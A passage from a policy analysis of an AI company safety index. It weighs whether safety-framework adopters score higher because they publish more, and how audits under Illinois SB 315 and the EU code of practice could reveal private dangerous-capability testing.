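The survey adds to this problem. Four of the five adopters answered it, compared with one of the four non-adopters. Answering is itself one of the 37 indicators, so companies that did not answer lost credit for it. They also missed the chance to describe outside testing and internal controls that they had not made public elsewhere.

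Adopters had 20 wins on risk assessment and 14 on current harms, which fits this explanation because their advantage shrinks when the evidence depends less on their own reports. This doesn't prove the explanation, because the two domains measure different things. A developer could test a model thoroughly, find it dangerous and then give it weak safeguards, while another could skip the tests and happen to release a model that refuses nearly everything.

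Settling the question requires access to each company's unpublished records, including its list of dangerous-capability tests, the dates staff ran them, the model version they used and the decisions that followed. If non-adopters had records similar to those of adopters, the risk-assessment grades would mostly reflect a difference in publishing habits.

Some of this information may soon exist. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, according to the Future of Life Institute, and auditors could examine tests that a company has not published. The EU's AI Office may be able to compare adopters with non-adopters sooner. Mistral, a non-adopter, has signed the European code of practice, and the model reports the code requires would show whether Mistral has been testing in private.
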